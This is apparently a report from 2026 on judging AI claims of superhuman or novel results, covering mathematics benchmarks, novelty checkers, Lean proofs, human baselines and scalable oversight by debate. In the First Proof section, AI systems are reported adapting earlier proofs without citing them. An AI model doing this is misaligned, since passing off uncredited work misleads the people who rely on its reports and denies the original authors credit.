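First Proof takes the first approach. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas, or intermediate results, from their current research. They had proved each one but had not published the proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that experts judged about five of an internal OpenAI model's solutions correct, and that a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's.

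In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves and obtained 39 proofs. Thirty specialists refereed them without knowing which system had written each one, and at least one proof passed for seven of the ten problems. The referees also assessed novelty and the accuracy of citations, which exposed a weakness in the design. A model that can't copy the answer to an unpublished problem can still adapt the proof of a similar one. *Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) reports that the systems did better when a problem resembled a published result. In several cases they translated an earlier proof line by line, keeping its terminology and notation, without citing it.

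Passing First Proof also can't add to what humanity knows, because the contributors already had the answers, just as the Imperial College laboratory already had its result on bacterial DNA before publishing it. A pass shows that a model can produce proofs missing from the recorded literature, which is good evidence that it could produce proofs nobody has found yet.

Questions that people solved only recently are a weaker substitute, because the answers spread quickly. Yao, Wang and Zhang tested seven AI agents on 40 questions from their collection. Without access to outside material, no agent solved more than seven questions. With the live web, the best agent solved 27, nearly always after fetching the published solution. Choosing questions solved after a model's training ended doesn't fully fix the problem. If an earlier version of the model found the solution, the developer may have passed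 that knowledge on to the newer version, so the researchers exclude such questions for that model.

The second approach uses problems that are still open. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) selected 68 conjectures, from the 652 problems open in August 2026, whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model gets one attempt, $300 and 72 hours to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. Fixing the list in advance also addresses Tao's complaint that developers announce their successes but not their failures.

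A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 (3%). GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none. Further attempts with larger budgets brought GPT-6 Astra's total to five, at a combined cost of over $220,000.

One of the five was a 1931 question that Erdős recalled as perhaps his first serious problem. The task is to choose n different whole numbers, none larger than N, so that no two selections from them have the same total, while keeping N as small as possible. For n = 4, the powers of 2 work (1, 2, 4 and 8), but 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work and need only N = 7. Erdős conjectured that N is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best earlier construction had reached about 22% of 2ⁿ, and GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be arbitrarily small.

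These problems have attracted specialists for decades, so a forgotten solution is much less likely than for the problems that Aletheia solved. GPT-6 Astra disproved one conjecture, problem 74, in all six attempts, and on a first look Adamczewski and Bloom judged that the six disproofs contained three distinct arguments. This is a little more reassuring, because a model that had memorised a published proof would more probably have repeated it. But Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a solution to an open problem need not contain a significant new idea, because even a famous problem may need only a small change to a known method that everyone had missed.

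### Automated novelty checks

Models now produce results faster than specialists can search for earlier versions of them. Liu reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing 372 families of results, from about 4,000 problems attempted. If one specialist spent a week searching the literature for each family, the search would take about seven years.

Software can do part of this work. ClaimNov, which Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, checks research proposals in four steps:

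1. A language model splits the proposal into a few separate claims, usually two or three.
2. The program finds the most similar claims in a set of earlier papers.
3. The model rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one, on a scale from 1 to 5.
4. A stronger model reads all these comparisons and accepts or rejects the proposal, naming the earlier paper if it rejects.

To measure how often such checks catch old work, the researchers rewrote 95 recent papers as 380 proposals, changing the wording and sometimes the motivation and structure. The original paper was always among the earlier papers available to the check. To measure false alarms, they used 400 ideas that a language model had generated from older papers and that other researchers later published at least in part. None of the earlier papers contained these ideas, so a good check should accept them as new.

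| Check | Disguised papers rejected | Ideas wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ClaimNov | 97% | 1.5% |
| CoI-Agent | 97% | 3.8% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 95% | 39.2% |
| AI Scientist v1 | 100% | 51.8% |
| Si and colleagues' check | 100% | 96.0% |
| ResearchAgent | 89% | 98.5% |
| ARC | 22% | 0% |
| ScholarEval | 0% | 0% |

The catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Si and colleagues' check rejected every disguised paper, but also nearly everything else. ScholarEval raised no false alarms because it rejected nothing. Only ClaimNov and CoI-Agent did well on both measures, and the difference between them could be due to chance.

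Even these two results provide little evidence about the search that the mathematicians failed at. Each disguised paper came with at most 20 earlier papers, always including the source, so the check had to recognise the source but didn't have to find it among millions of publications. In another test, ClaimNov had to pick out the earlier paper that a human reviewer had cited against a proposal, from a set of about 20. It ranked the right paper first only 21% of the time, whereas a simple ranking by text similarity did so 37% of the time. All the tests also used AI research, where most relevant papers are recent and online, but a mathematician may need a remark from 1961 or a theorem in German.

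Porto built a checker for mathematics that searches two indexes containing about 17 million theorem statements in total. He tried it on papers that their authors had withdrawn because someone else had already published the result. The main obstacle was that the earlier results often predated online preprints and were missing from the indexes. An automated check is therefore most useful when it finds a possible match, which a person can confirm by reading the earlier paper, but people still have to search for earlier work themselves if it finds nothing.

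### Why a Lean proof establishes truth but not novelty

Lean can check every step of a proof, but it can't check who proved the theorem first. If a student types in Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, Lean will accept it just as it would a mathematician's proof of an original theorem. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction.

A formal statement can also miss the intended question. If somebody had formalised the same misreadings, Lean would have accepted proofs of all 50 technically correct answers that missed Erdős's meaning. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which a system tried 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. The nine came from seven problems, and the system had unambiguously resolved only four of those problems. The others were variants, parts of a problem, or statements whose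 wording allowed more than one reading.

Some researchers treat a theorem as new if it is missing from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of proved results. Porto points out that most old theorems would pass this test, because Mathlib contains only a small part of published mathematics. So would endless trivial statements that nobody has recorded, such as the sum of two particular 50-digit numbers.

A Lean proof does help the search by specifying exactly what has been proved. After Lean verified the proof for problem 728, participants in the site's forum searched for earlier work and found the papers that the proof resembled.

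### Four results that nobody had recorded

Searching for earlier work is much easier when the claim concerns a famous conjecture, because specialists have been watching for a solution for decades. Four results from 2026 gave new answers to questions of this kind, though much of the surrounding material was already known.

The unit distance conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős arranged the points in a square grid and obtained about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that this must happen for every arrangement. OpenAI's model proved that for some fixed ε above zero, there are arrangements of arbitrarily many points with at least n^(1 + ε) such pairs. In the explicit version that Alon and colleagues worked out, ε is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸.

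Erdős's construction uses more and more primes in one number system, while the model's keeps the primes fixed and lets the number systems grow, the step Tsimerman had found daunting. Applying this to unit distances was new, but Golod and Shafarevich had shown in 1964 how to build endless towers of suitable number systems. Other mathematicians had used such towers to design codes and pack spheres. A counting step in the proof also resembles one that Ellenberg and Venkatesh published in 2007. Wood believes the right specialists could have found the counterexample, and objects that the model's paper doesn't properly cite these closely related ideas.

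Nobody doubts that the result itself was new. Alon thinks that every mathematician in the field had tried the problem, so a published disproof would almost certainly have been noticed. Days later, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. OpenAI's disproof was already public by then, so Claude Mythos's counts as a rediscovery even if it was fully independent.

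The second result concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a map must be reversible if its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a map in three dimensions, found with Claude Fable 5, that meets this condition but isn't reversible, because it sends different points to the same place.

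The map was new, but the method of checking it was already known. Anyone can calculate the determinant and compare the points, and software does both in seconds. Extending the counterexample to higher dimensions was also routine, because adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in each one. The two-dimensional case, which interests specialists most, remains open.

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and the company published the proof in both ordinary mathematics and Lean. Mathematicians had already shown that a proof would settle two other central problems, the restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, in every dimension. People had proved the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture in 2025, so the models added only another proof of that case.

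The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is a conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The positions of those zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced a proof, produced with Claude, whose method extends to a more general form of the hypothesis. The theorem was new. Mathematicians had already published many results that assumed the hypothesis, and those results are now proved without that assumption.

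It is harder to tell how far the proof relies on known methods. Liu reports that Alpöge released it as a Lean file of about 17 million lines with a short explanatory note, not as a conventional paper. The file establishes that the theorem is true, but it doesn't show which ideas are original. Mathematicians will have to turn it into an argument people can follow before they can compare it with earlier work, as the nine commentators did for the unit distance proof.

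Alpöge worked with Claude on two of these results, so the credit belongs partly to a person. Adamczewski and Bloom note that developers often leave the amount of human guidance unclear, and mathematicians may have steered the search in unpublished ways. The unit distance disproof is a better example of what an AI system can discover alone, because the model produced the original proof in one attempt, without human help along the way.

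### How to search for earlier work

The Erdős cases suggest the following order. The first steps are quick, and they prevent wasted effort later.

1. Write down exactly what the model has established, and confirm with somebody who knows the subject that it answers the intended question. Most of Aletheia's correct answers would have gone no further.
2. Save the model's logs, and note its training cut-off and whether it had access to the web. Look in the logs for any paper that it opened or quoted.
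3. Start a fresh session with a model that can search the web, give it only the question, and ask for published solutions and partial results. Tell it to look even if a website lists the question as open. Repeat this with a second model.
4. Ask separately about the method. A theorem may be new although its proof is a close copy of another one, as in the second round of First Proof.
5. Search for more general theorems, special cases and the same idea in other fields' vocabulary. The paper that settled problem 515 never mentioned the question.
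6. Follow the citations forward from the paper that first posed the question. Include older journals, other languages, textbooks and competition problems.
7. Read every close match in full. Check that it came out before the model's result and that its definitions agree, because a small difference in a definition can change the theorem.
8. Send the result privately to several specialists, including people whose methods the proof resembles. Ask about unpublished work too, since no database contains it. After OpenAI released results on ten open problems in August 2026, Liu reports, researchers in the field raised the possibility that some key ideas had come from their own unpublished work.
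9. Publish the result with a list of the places searched, invite corrections, and change the claim if somebody finds an earlier version.

The announcement should match what the search found:

| Finding | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| The model found a paper with the answer | "The model located a published solution." |
| The model worked out an answer that was already in print | "The model rediscovered a known result", with the earlier source |
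| The answer follows quickly from published theorems | "The model derived this from the following published results", with a list |
| An earlier proof exists, but it uses a different argument | "The model found a new proof of a known result." |
| The search found no earlier version | "We found no earlier solution", with the places and dates searched |

Bubeck and colleagues call a language model's unsuccessful search a "soft certificate" that the literature probably doesn't contain a solution. Mathematicians including Bloom and Tao now post such searches on the Erdős website so others can see where people have already looked.

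A search that finds no earlier version of an answer is less reassuring when the problem is obscure. Aletheia produced its own answers to eight problems, and four of those answers were already in print. Suppose that half of all such answers are old and that a careful search finds 80% of the earlier versions. Out of 100 answers, the search would identify 40 as old and leave 60, of which ten, or one in six, would be rediscoveries. For a famous conjecture, perhaps only one answer in 100 would be old to begin with, and the same search would reduce that to about one in 500.

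If a search finds no earlier proof, that isn't enough to justify calling an obscure problem "previously unsolved" or its new proof "the first proof." A developer could write instead: "We found no earlier proof of this statement in the databases and journals listed below, which we searched up to 1 December 2026. Three specialists in the subject knew of none. The proof adapts methods from the papers we cite. We would welcome any earlier reference."

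## Judging one claim against all three baselines

A developer may need to word its claim differently for each baseline, even when all the evidence comes from one test. In this invented example, a company trains a model on crop diseases and drafts the headline "Our model knows more about crop disease than humans do". Its evidence is a test of 1,000 questions, each needing a short written answer such as the name of a fungus or a gene.

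| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| Average of the nine labellers | 55% |
| Best labeller | 68% |
| The labellers' vote | 81% |
| Model | 84% |
| Specialists with references, each in their own subject | 85% |

An independent panel of plant pathologists set the answer key. Where no publication settled a question, the panel accepted an answer if it found the reasoning convincing. The company then looked for earlier sources of the model's 840 correct answers. It found 810 stated in print, another 24 that follow from combining separate publications, and no source for the remaining six. A laboratory tested those six, confirmed two and could not settle the other four.

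### The verdict at each baseline

The model beat the best labeller by 16 points. The standard error of that difference is about 1.9 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Picking the best labeller after scoring tends to overstate that person's ability, which makes the model's win more convincing.

Its lead over the labellers' vote is only 3 points. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.16² + 1.24²) = 1.7 points. The 95% interval would run from −0.3 to 6.3 points, so the vote might be just as good. But Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing scores question by question when both sides answered the same ones. Suppose the model alone was right on b = 110 questions and the vote alone on c = 80. With n = 1,000 questions, the standard error is then

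√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(190 − 0.9) / 1,000 = 1.4 percentage points.

The interval narrows to 0.3–5.7 points, so the model is probably better than the vote, though perhaps by very little. The vote beat the best labeller by 13 points, so denoising could explain most of the model's lead over individuals.

The specialists finished one point ahead of the model. If they alone were right on 95 questions and the model alone on 85, the interval for the difference runs from 3.6 points in the specialists' favour to 1.6 points in the model's. The test therefore can't show which is more accurate, or that they are equally accurate. To claim equal accuracy, the company should have decided beforehand how large a shortfall it would accept from the model. This result would rule out a shortfall of 4 points but not one of 3. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one point, the company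 would need about 14,000 questions. Even then, different specialists might have scored higher or lower.

The 810 stated answers add nothing to the recorded literature. The 24 implied answers need individual review, because some may be obvious to anyone who has read both papers and others may be conclusions specialists had missed for years. The two confirmed answers are the best candidates for new knowledge, although the laboratory supplied the evidence for them. Lucky guesses are unlikely because the answers were written rather than chosen from a list. On a test with four options per question, guessing would get at least two out of six right almost half the time.

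Two confirmations out of six also give little evidence of how reliable the model's next unpublished answers will be. The usual formula for a 95% interval gives −4% to 71%, but a rate can't be negative. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this formula usually understates the uncertainty in small samples. One alternative they recommend, the Wilson interval, gives 10% to 70%.

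The results support these sentences:

| Result | Sentence it supports |
|---|---|
| 84% against 68% for the best labeller | "The model answered more questions correctly than any of the nine people who labelled its training data." |
| 84% against 81% for the vote | "The model scored 3 points higher than the labellers' vote (95% interval 0.3 to 5.7)." |
| 84% against 85% for specialists | "Specialists with references scored one point higher than the model, a difference too small for this test to show which is more accurate." |
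| 810 answers stated in print | "Of the model's 840 correct answers, 810 were already in print." |
| 24 implied answers | "Another 24 follow from published findings that we have not seen combined elsewhere." |
| 6 answers with no source found | "We found no earlier source for six answers. Experiments have confirmed two, and four remain unsettled." |

None of these sentences supports the draft headline. An accurate headline would be "On questions about crop disease, our model beats the people who trained it".

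### A worse score with more new answers

Suppose the company has a second model that scores only 40% on the same questions, well below the average labeller. Ten of its 400 correct answers are absent from the literature, and experiments have confirmed all ten. This model scores 44 points lower than the first but has produced five times as many confirmed new answers.

Without those new answers, the first model's score would fall from 84% to 83.8% and the second's from 40% to 39%. A total score gives a fact found in every textbook the same weight as one that nobody has published. Someone who knew only the two totals could not tell which model had produced more new answers, or whether either had produced any. A program that only looked up published answers might outscore both models without producing any new ones.

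Looking up answers made a large difference in the mathematics tests by Yao and colleagues. For example, all 28 attempts at Erdős problem 152 failed without the live web. With it, 11 of 14 attempts succeeded, each after opening the problem's web page or a discussion that linked to a proof.

The number of new answers should also be weighed against the number of tests needed to find them. Suppose the laboratory had to test 200 of the second model's unpublished answers to find the ten that were right. That is 20 tests per correct answer, compared with three for the first model. A research institute that can test answers cheaply might still prefer the second model, while a farmer who needs a diagnosis should choose the first. For a fair count, the laboratory would also have to test any unpublished answers from the first model that the panel had marked wrong.

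### Which baseline suits which purpose

| Purpose of the claim | Baseline | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing annotators | The labellers as the employer now uses them: one typical labeller, or a vote | The same items and scoring rules for people and model, with an independent answer key if accuracy matters |
| Advising professionals | The best available expert whom the user could otherwise consult, with normal references and time | A comparison of professionals working with and without the model, including the harm from bad advice |
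| Supervising a model that may know more than its raters | The raters without help, and experts who can check the answers | The raters' accuracy with and without help, reported separately for the model's right and wrong answers |
| Claiming discovery | The recorded literature | A documented search, a proof or experiment, and independent expert review |

If an employer pays nine people to answer each question and takes their vote, the crop model would replace that vote. The model's advantage is then 3 points, rather than the 29 points it has over the average labeller.

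Where no answer key exists, an employer can test whether the model agrees with people as well as they agree with one another. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a way to do this with at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out each annotator in turn and compares how well that person and the model match the others. The model passes if it wins at least half of these comparisons, after an allowance for its lower cost.

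That test needs the same people to label every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It takes at least three human labels for each item and replaces one with the model's. By default, the model passes if the data show that this raises disagreement by less than 10%. About 100 items are often enough. Even with the best instructions for each model, only 95 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed, so an employer should run the test on its own task.

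Neither test can detect mistakes that the model shares with the annotators. In the earlier example of the ten scans, a comparison based on agreement would favour Model M, which copied the labellers' majority, over Model T, which made no mistakes.

A model's own score is only a starting point for judging how well it advises professionals. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that getting from a test result to a consequential claim usually takes more than one step, and that each step needs its own evidence. The crop model answered written questions, but an agronomist using it has to decide which details of a sick plant to describe and whether to trust the reply.

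In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) gave 101 American generalist physicians six cases each, based on real requests for a specialist's advice. Every physician handled two cases with conventional references, two with GPT-5.4 available and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved their plans, but physicians with AI help still scored below leading models working alone. They often left out good recommendations that the model had given them. Adding all its suggestions to their own plans would have given them a higher score than either they or the model achieved. The model's solo score therefore didn't predict how much it would help physicians.

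*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) describes a simpler design in which physicians write a plan using standard references, then see an AI recommendation and may revise their plan. This can reveal both harmful and useful changes, but some of the improvement may come from taking a second look rather than from the AI's advice.

Supervision is harder to test because the raters may be unable to recognise a right answer. In the crop example, the labellers' vote was wrong on 110 questions that the model answered correctly. If the company trained the model further on that vote, it would penalise those correct answers. The sandwiching design can measure this problem. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) explains that researchers compare the results of non-expert supervision with those of expert supervision. A smaller gap means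 that the method for helping the non-experts works better.

One such method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested it with non-experts who chose between a true and a false statement about science or technology. The non-experts' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards, while a single AI adviser arguing for one side produced no gain. Guessing would score 50%, so even after a debate the judges were far from reliable supervisors.

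In the fact-checking experiments from *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), debate didn't help raters when the assistant was right or hurt them when it was wrong. Raters tended to over-rely on the assistant when they saw its verdict together with its evidence or its confidence. An average can hide this over-reliance, because gains on the questions where the assistant is right may outweigh the mistakes it causes on others.

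People need to review a discovery claim even when several models agree. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) uses models to judge answers to 82 unsolved problems in mathematics and theoretical physics. It cautions that those judges may share errors, so independent experts still have to establish whether an answer is correct and new.

### Common errors and their signs

A medical comparison shows how several choices can combine to produce an impressive ratio. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) presents an AI system that correctly diagnosed 80% of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The paper describes this as four times the 20% average of generalist physicians.

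Of the 21 physicians, 17 worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, who in practice might refer such patients to specialists. The best of them scored 41%, which cuts the ratio to about two. The researchers barred them from using outside resources because the published cases were online. That was sensible, but allowing printed textbooks or a search tool that blocked the journal would have made the test fairer.

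Nori and colleagues acknowledge these limits and ask whether AI should be compared with individual physicians or with whole hospital teams. They correctly specify generalists in their abstract, but in their introduction they shorten the result to "surpassing experienced physicians by 4x". A reader who saw only that phrase could reasonably think the system had beaten specialists.

Finding a weak baseline doesn't prove that people are better than the model. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* concluded in 2023 that claims of superhuman language ability lacked good evidence, but that the opposite claim did too. Several signs suggest that a comparison needs a closer look:

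- Changing the baseline between the result and the headline. The results name a particular group, such as nine labellers or 21 generalists, but the headline says "humans", "doctors" or "experts".
- Choosing the weakest humans. The developer gives a job title and an average score, but not how it recruited people or how well the best of them did. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks for the number of participants, their qualifications and how the developer recruited them.
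- Denying people references. The instructions require answers from memory, or the model can search the web while the people can't. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also asks developers to describe the resources that people had.
- Treating a close result as a win or a tie. The developer gives percentages without the number of questions or an interval, or takes "no significant difference" to mean "equally good".
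- Treating an unsuccessful search as proof of novelty. The announcement says "first" or "previously unknown" but doesn't list where anyone looked, or it relies on an automated check alone.

Even a good automated check can miss the old part of a proposal. Liu and colleagues took 100 research ideas they had reason to think were new and added one contribution from an earlier paper to each. ClaimNov, their checker, accepted 91 of them, correctly, since most of each idea was still new. But it ranked the source of the borrowed part first for only 25 of the 100. A developer who took acceptance to mean that everything in a proposal was new would have claimed credit for somebody else's work.
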